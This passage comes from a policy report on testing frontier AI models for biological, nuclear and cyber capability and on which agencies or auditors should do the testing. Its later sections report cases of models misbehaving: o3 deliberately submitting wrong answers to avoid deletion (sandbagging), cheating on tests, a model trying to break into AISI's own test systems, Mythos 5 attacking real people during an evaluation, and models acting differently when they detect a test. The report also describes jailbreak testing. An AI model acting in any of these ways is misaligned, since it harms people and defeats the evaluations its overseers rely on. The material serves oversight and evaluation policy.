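| Energy Department | None over AI developers as such | Cleared staff; strongest on nuclear weapons | About $25 billion for the NNSA, nearly all for other work | Works with AI companies on supercomputing |
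| Private verifiers | None | Few clearances; some are strong on biology or deception | Mostly grants and fees | May need the developer's money or goodwill |
| Developer's own staff | They work for the developer | Few clearances; know the model best | By far the most | Their employer profits from the release |

### CAISI's expertise and weak position

CAISI has been testing frontier models for longer than any other part of the US government. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

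CAISI's official job is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list does not include nuclear weapons. CAISI gets specialist help from the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories among the first members. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

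CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A pending House bill would raise this to $20 million, though its sponsor, Rep. Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. A separate loan of $10 million over two years brings the current total to about $15 million a year. Most of any new money would probably go to people and secure facilities. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that running a model for tests costs little compared with training it, whereas the few qualified experts can earn far more at AI companies.

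More money would not make CAISI independent of the White House. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The ban may not cover Chinese models, since NIST has posted CAISI's assessment of one released on 16 June. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others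 think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

CAISI could use more influence. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's results had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers and cabinet members fought over. A statute could protect CAISI by giving it a permanent legal basis, giving its director a fixed term, and requiring it to publish at least a summary of every result.

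### The NSA and the nuclear laboratories

The NSA's director already decides which models count as "covered" under the June executive order. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency is an obvious choice for testing whether a model can break into computers, because it has long experience of doing so, as well as staff with security clearances, classified networks and an AI Security Center.

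The NSA is also a customer of AI developers. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's organisation for fighting in cyberspace. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force that he set up to put commercial models on the most secret government systems. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the talks with developers are also meant to help the NSA acquire the best AI faster. This creates a conflict of interest. If the NSA found that a model could break into well-defended networks, it might prefer to keep quiet about the danger to the public because the model would be useful to the agency. A law could reduce this conflict by allowing the NSA to use models it receives for testing only for that purpose.

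The NSA should probably take part in cyber testing, even though its secrecy makes it hard to oversee. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complains that a developer can decline to take part but can't contest the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). Rep. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thinks it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access, but wants the Commerce Department to have a role too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

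The Energy Department is best placed to judge nuclear risk. The laboratories of its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) design and maintain American warheads, so their staff can tell whether secret information is correct or merely plausible. In 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced that they had jointly built a classifier for nuclear questions, which distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The department also controls information about weapon design, which US law treats as secret regardless of who produces it. Nobody knows how a court would apply that rule to an AI model's output.

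According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety. The move would bring CAISI closer to classified expertise and powerful computers. But the Energy Department has its own partnerships with AI companies, so the conflict would not disappear.

A simpler solution would be to let CAISI coordinate the tests and require the other agencies to lend it staff: the NNSA for nuclear questions, the NSA for cyber and health agencies for biology. The TRAINS Taskforce already has roughly this membership. But Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements this needs do not yet exist in usable form, and that getting classified intelligence to the testers may be much harder than gathering it was.

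### What Britain's institute gets without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at an eighth of the British figure, while Transformer, which also counts the loan, puts it at about a sixth. The UK institute is not a regulator, and a company can refuse to give it a model.

Companies have given Britain's AI Security Institute deep access to their models. In September 2025 OpenAI said that it had let the institute's testers use versions of its models without certain safeguards, try unreleased safeguards, read its internal policy guidance and see the reasoning of its safety monitors. The testers looked for ways around the biological safeguards and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to fixes. OpenAI got free expert testing in return, though the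 institute does not certify any model as safe.

Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses, or it may have reported its findings privately. In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT agent.

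The British example shows that a well-funded government team can become useful to developers within a few years. It is weaker evidence that voluntary access will last, because the companies have had little to lose by granting it. A company might give much less access if it expected a bad test result to block its release. An American law could start from OpenAI's 2025 list of what it shared and make that access compulsory.

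### Cantwell's framework and the dispute over private verifiers

Senator Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 combines public and private testers. NIST would write measurable standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, including separate standards for open-source models. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers meet the standards. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers should not release a covered model until it has passed such an audit.

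This is a large change for Cantwell. Earlier in 2026 she cosponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, under which CAISI would set only voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call. The framework contains no legislative text, so a bill would still have to specify who chooses and pays the auditors.

The committee aide suggested that national security experts handle weapons questions and third parties handle deception. This division is sensible, but the government's biologists would need to know what the deception testers had found before they could interpret their own results. If a model hides its abilities when it suspects a test, a low score in biology is weak evidence that it lacks them.

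Rep. Gottheimer would rely much more on the government. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would send covered models to the NSA for review of chemical, biological, radiological and cyber risks. He argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace such reviews. Most private testers do lack clearances today, but the government also lacks capacity, at least at CAISI, and the NSA would have to borrow biologists. Private testers can also work for the government without replacing it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), for example, describes a chemistry test that the company Scale published in October to help agencies judge the risk of AI models.

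Supporters of a private market think it would adapt faster than an agency. Three of them praise the FRONTIER Act, which would create a Commerce Department official to oversee such a market, in *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements from Rep. Trahan's office. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers can adapt to new technology in a way that fixed rules cannot. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says they would build capacity quickly and look at how companies use models internally.

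Competition over real-world outcomes could keep verifiers careful about common faults, but it would work very slowly for rare disasters. Suppose a careless verifier raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The catastrophe would still take a century to occur, on average, and until then the careless verifier would look as good as a careful one and probably charge less.

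Khan also doubts that a market for private testing is needed yet. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to assess, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner and would not depend on the companies' fees. The small number of developers will matter less if every new version and internal deployment needs a test, and Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private testers could then make sense.

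Eastland reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". He is right about some of them, because there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape human control. Two competent assessors could reach different answers, and neither could prove the other wrong. But his objection applies equally to the developer's own assessment, and it does not apply to findings that anyone can check. For example, OpenAI could check for itself the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

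The Trump officials who distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism also had a reasonable concern. An evaluator who favours slower development might well interpret an unclear result pessimistically, just as a company with a launch date might interpret it optimistically. Publishing the evaluators' funding and methods, and letting developers repeat disputed tests, would help more than excluding everyone with known opinions, which would rule out most experts in the field.

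Supervised company staff could still do some of the testing. They know the model, already have access to everything and could run short tests on each small update. But the supervisor has to understand the testing well enough to notice when something is missing, which the FAA failed to do at Boeing. Until CAISI is much larger, it would be safer to limit company staff to routine tests that officials can repeat on a random sample.

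### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Even without bribery, a company can prefer auditors who ask fewer questions, and the stricter ones will lose business.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured this effect. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to report on their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant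 as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

AI audits would be harder to check because nobody can measure catastrophic risk with an instrument. But a second team could repeat a sample of refusal tests, or look for safeguard failures that the first team missed. The Gujarat study therefore gives fairly good support for having the regulator assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and check their work.

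Developers could easily afford the common fund. If companies with combined yearly revenue of $100 billion paid for $100 million of testing, the levy would be 0.1% of their revenue. Assigning testers would be harder, because perhaps only two or three organisations could test a model well for biological risk. Rotating so few testers would prevent close relationships with one company but give the regulator little choice. Testers would also find it hard to avoid hiring people from the developers. Khan therefore recommends waiting periods between jobs and rules against working on a former employer's models.

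Making verifiers legally liable for careless reports would also make them more careful, especially if an insurer inspected their work. But a small verifier could not pay for a catastrophe, and very harsh liability rules might lead good verifiers to refuse to test the riskiest models. Fining verifiers or revoking their licences when a repeat test exposes careless work would be more practical than waiting for a disaster.

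### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

A tester with only the public interface sees what an ordinary user sees. If the model gives dangerous instructions, its safeguards have failed, but if it refuses, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Public access is still useful after release, because a tester with an anonymous account can check the actual product without giving the company a chance to prepare.

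The tester needs a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and developers often give CAISI one already. Tests of this version can show that the model has an ability but can't fully rule one out, because the tester may have used poor prompts or the model may have performed below its ability.

The model's written reasoning and the logs of its actions show how it reached a result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. In a biological test, the logs can show whether the model solved a problem itself or copied the answer from a website, which affects the estimate of uplift. They may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. Older logs from the company's own tests are useful too, since Anthropic found its January incident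 only by searching its own. The written reasoning is incomplete, however, because a model can reach an answer for reasons it does not write down.

Information about training helps a tester interpret the scores. A model may score well because its training data included the test questions, or badly because the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses from that data. A user with the weights could undo the removal by training the model on those papers. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA information about training, safety tests and deployment plans along with the model. Khan suggests that companies publishing safety reports also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, so that someone can check whether trade secrecy justified each omission.

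Access to the weights allows the most thorough tests. Testers can retrain the model to bring out abilities it had not shown, study its internal workings, and confirm that the model they tested is the one the company releases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers who can only send questions and read answers will miss important faults. Testers do not always need their own copy, because a company can let them retrain and examine the model on its servers, with controls that prevent copying.

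Nuclear tests are the main exception, because an NNSA scientist may not enter secret details of bomb design into a company's ordinary servers. Either the company has to build an approved classified facility with cleared staff, or the government has to run the model on its own.

Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. If every organisation holding the weights has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a theft is 1% with the developer alone and about 6% with five testers as well. If one of those testers has poor security and a 10% chance of theft, the total rises to about 14%. A theft would be irreversible, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards. This is a strong reason to have private verifiers test the model on the developer's servers and to allow copies only at a few secure government sites.

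The law would also have to stop developers from using security as an excuse to restrict or refuse testing. The Associated Press notes that companies can now limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them at all. A statute could guarantee every official tester access to the system without its safeguards, the logs and the training information, and let the authority demand the weights if a serious question remained. A company that thought a tester's security too weak could offer equivalent access on its own premises, but it could not refuse the test.

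## How to test for biological, nuclear and cyber capability

Even a tester with full access to a model has to turn a broad worry, such as whether the model could help someone start an epidemic, into something measurable. The usual method has six steps. The tester describes the threat, chooses tasks that represent its hard parts, gets the model to perform those tasks as well as it can, compares the results with what people can do without the model, tests the safeguards separately, and judges the results against a threshold set in advance.

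### From a threat to a threshold

A good description of a threat covers who the attacker is, what they want to do and what help they lack. Anthropic has two such descriptions for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the company's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Testing therefore requires beginners for CB-1 and experts working on hard research problems for CB-2. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

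The tester looks for the steps at which an attacker would probably fail and chooses a harmless substitute task for each. A task that most beginners can already do with a search engine reveals little about the model, even if it sounds dangerous. A determined attacker would rephrase questions, add software tools and try again after a failure, so the tester has to do the same, using a version of the model that does not refuse.

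The tester has to choose a baseline for comparison, usually the internet without AI. A developer might prefer to compare its new model with models already on the market and argue that it adds little, which is reasonable for one release but misleading over a series. If each of ten releases made an attacker 30% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make success almost 14 times as likely.

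Testers can measure safeguards by how often a model refuses forbidden requests that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety rules. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another measure is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request. In December 2025 the UK government reported that this time had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

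Testers find more weaknesses when they can see how the defences respond. Anthropic let American and British government testers see the scores its classifiers gave their attempts, so they could refine their attacks. In the company's experience, long collaborations exposed more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

Safeguard test results go out of date quickly because companies keep adjusting their filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The company wanted to stop blocking legitimate work, and it kept its bar on sensitive fields such as virology. The new filters may block dangerous requests as reliably as the old ones did, but tests of the old filters cannot confirm that.

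Fixing a threshold before a test stops people from changing it once they know the score. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it. Without such a number, a company can call any increase modest. The 15-day figure is also an estimate, which is weaker evidence than timing a second group of experts who worked without the model.

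### Biology: high scores and small measured uplift

Written questions are the cheapest way to test a model's biological knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 covers practical laboratory problems and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model of the time beat 94% of expert virologists on the test, even in their own specialities. Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the new model Beam among the highest scorers on the 107 questions that do not require images, of which human experts answered 21.1% correctly. The report adds that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

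Zhang and colleagues then studied people using such models. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and worked on computer tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

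The results were quite different in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked without human help on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Earlier laboratory studies, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had been small or short.

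| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Completing the three core tasks |
| Result with models, relative to the internet alone | 4.16 times | 0.79 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

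In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The confidence interval is so wide that the models could have cut a beginner's chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Some results suggested that models helped. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, they estimated that models made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

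The high test scores and the weak laboratory result can both be right. The expert who writes a test question has already picked out the details that matter, while a beginner at a bench has to notice those details, describe them to the model and recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and the models often gave users wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Zhang and colleagues found that even on computer tasks, models alone often did better than novices using them.

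A single hard step can also hide a large improvement elsewhere. Suppose a project has two steps, making a plan and carrying it out by hand. A beginner has a 20% chance of getting the plan right and then a 5% chance of carrying it out, which is 1% overall. A model raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the second unchanged, so the overall chance rises to 4%, quadrupling the danger from each beginner who tries. But in a trial with 75 people in each group, about one person would succeed without the model and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

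Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

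The trial is still the best public evidence on beginners in a laboratory, and it makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect. It is much weaker evidence about later models. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the participants started work, so laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release. Their best use is probably to check every year or so whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

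### Nuclear weapons: a test with secret answers

Someone grading a biology test can usually find the right answers in published research. Governments classify much of the information needed to grade a test on nuclear weapon design, because it would help someone build a bomb. Even the grades can reveal secrets, since they can show a company which of its model's answers are correct. A fully public test would have to avoid the most important questions. In a press release quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic called these risks hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone".

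The company therefore turned to the NNSA and its weapons laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 they had worked together for more than a year on how to use Claude safely in top secret settings. Their main public result is the classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier to detect signs of nuclear risk in conversations. The NNSA listed the signs. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Dividing the work this way presumably let officials tell the company what to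 look for without giving it weapon designs. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations, where early data suggested that it worked well, and has promised to share the approach with other developers.

The reported accuracy of 96% means about 12 mistakes in 300 prompts. It combines two kinds of error, missing a dangerous conversation and flagging a harmless one. Because dangerous conversations are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a monitoring team. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches every dangerous one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

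The 96% figure also measures only a safeguard, not Claude's ability to help design a weapon, which testers would have to measure separately and in secret. Cleared weapons experts would need to grade the model's answers and separate anything new in them from what an attacker could already find in open literature. They would also have to judge how much the answers would help an attacker who still lacked the nuclear material.

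### Cyber: attacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests can come closer to a real attack than biological or nuclear tests, because a model can attack a computer network from start to finish without physical work or materials. Testers use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack safely.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

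GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately left any route into the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The testers gave the models only a final goal, control of the simulated company's research systems. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

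Several features of the test made the attack easier than it might be in reality. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. An important Windows protection was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a password, so the test mostly measured what an attacker can do after getting into the network. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network as well as inside it.

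Other features made the result an underestimate. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved their performance. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027.

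A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it can either find unknown flaws in many critical systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The range is a reasonable substitute for the second test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The December runs are stronger evidence than that statement, although one small simulated network cannot represent every hardened target.

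These tests need strong containment. After Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of its evaluations in July, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work at the end of September. These included monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

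### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. One success would have been enough to show that it could solve it, but 12 out of 12 is also evidence that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs.

A series of failures supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose that each attempt to get dangerous help from a model succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

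(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When a model has no successes in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is close to 3/n if that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

That matters because a user can try many times. At a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

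| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Chance of a success in 10 tries at that rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The true rate may be far lower than the upper bound, or even zero. But to be confident that someone with 100 tries has no more than a 1% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a success. Automated tests can reach that number, but a laboratory trial with 30,000 beginners is not feasible. The median cost of a run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price 30,000 attempts would cost about $5 million.

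The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Sixty rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 60, and an attacker may think of a trick that no tester tried, so the real uncertainty after a clean test is larger than 3/n.

Account checks can make it harder to get forbidden answers from a model. GPT-6 Astra let through 8.5% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If its mistakes were independent, someone who made ten such requests would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. If OpenAI also had an even chance of closing the account after each refused request, the person's chance of ever getting an answer from that account would fall to about 16%, but the person might open another one. Testers should therefore try to get past the whole system, including account checks, rather than the model's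 refusals alone.

Testers can justifiably report that a model helped people do a specified task, or that none of 300 attempts of certain kinds succeeded, but not that the model is unable to help with a weapon. A stronger case for safety would combine several kinds of evidence, such as the model's failure at easier steps, good safeguards and little sign that the model improves skilled users' performance.

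### Weak elicitation and tests that models have outgrown

A model may fail a test because the tester did not draw out its full ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular observed no successful attack on fully hardened ones. In a later AISI test, the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 attempts. Both results could be correct, because the targets differed and a configuration error by AISI helped the model. But a regulator who had seen only Irregular's result could easily have underestimated the model.

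Scoring can also hide what a model can do. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero points whenever it refused to answer. This is a sensible way to measure what a user gets from a product with its safeguards on, but it would badly understate what someone could do with a stolen copy.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Models sometimes cheat, for example by looking for the answers instead of solving the problem. AISI searched its records for cheating and treats the number of cases it found as a minimum. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. That attempt is also a warning, because it was a kind of attack.

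Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model could exploit almost any software flaw.

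The Zero Energy test took five months to build and was obsolete as soon as it was finished. A statute that named particular tests would therefore be out of date almost immediately. The statute could instead name the ability of concern, such as breaking into a hardened network without human help, and require the testing agency to keep replacing its tests. The agency should also keep some of its tests secret.

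### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test, and this problem is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model, flagged that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

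A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so suspicion alone does not prove that its behavior changes. The rate of suspicion in tests would be easier to interpret alongside the rate in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test almost all the time, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work.

Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which direction.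 That estimate would matter more to a regulator than the share of transcripts affected.

Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone might be grading them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The tests still had some value, because the models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

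Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Developers should therefore not excuse bad behaviour in a test merely because the model thought nothing was real.

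The main danger in weapons tests is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an intermediate case, in which OpenAI's o3 had a reason to protect itself but no instruction to do so. Researchers gave it a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would face deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones.

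A tester who can read a model's reasoning has a good chance of catching a model that is hiding an ability. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found, in tests of new models before release, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Testers can also retrain the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already and was not using it.

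A regulator could also ask developers to run the same tasks twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once in a setting as close as possible to real use, and to report the difference in results. A small difference would be reassuring only if the model did not recognise the realistic version as a test. OpenAI warns that settings that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers would have to check whether each new model recognises the test.

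## Turning a test result into a binding decision

If no law specifies what happens after an alarming test result, officials have to improvise. The Commerce Department did so when it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable without a statute specifying which results would justify a block.

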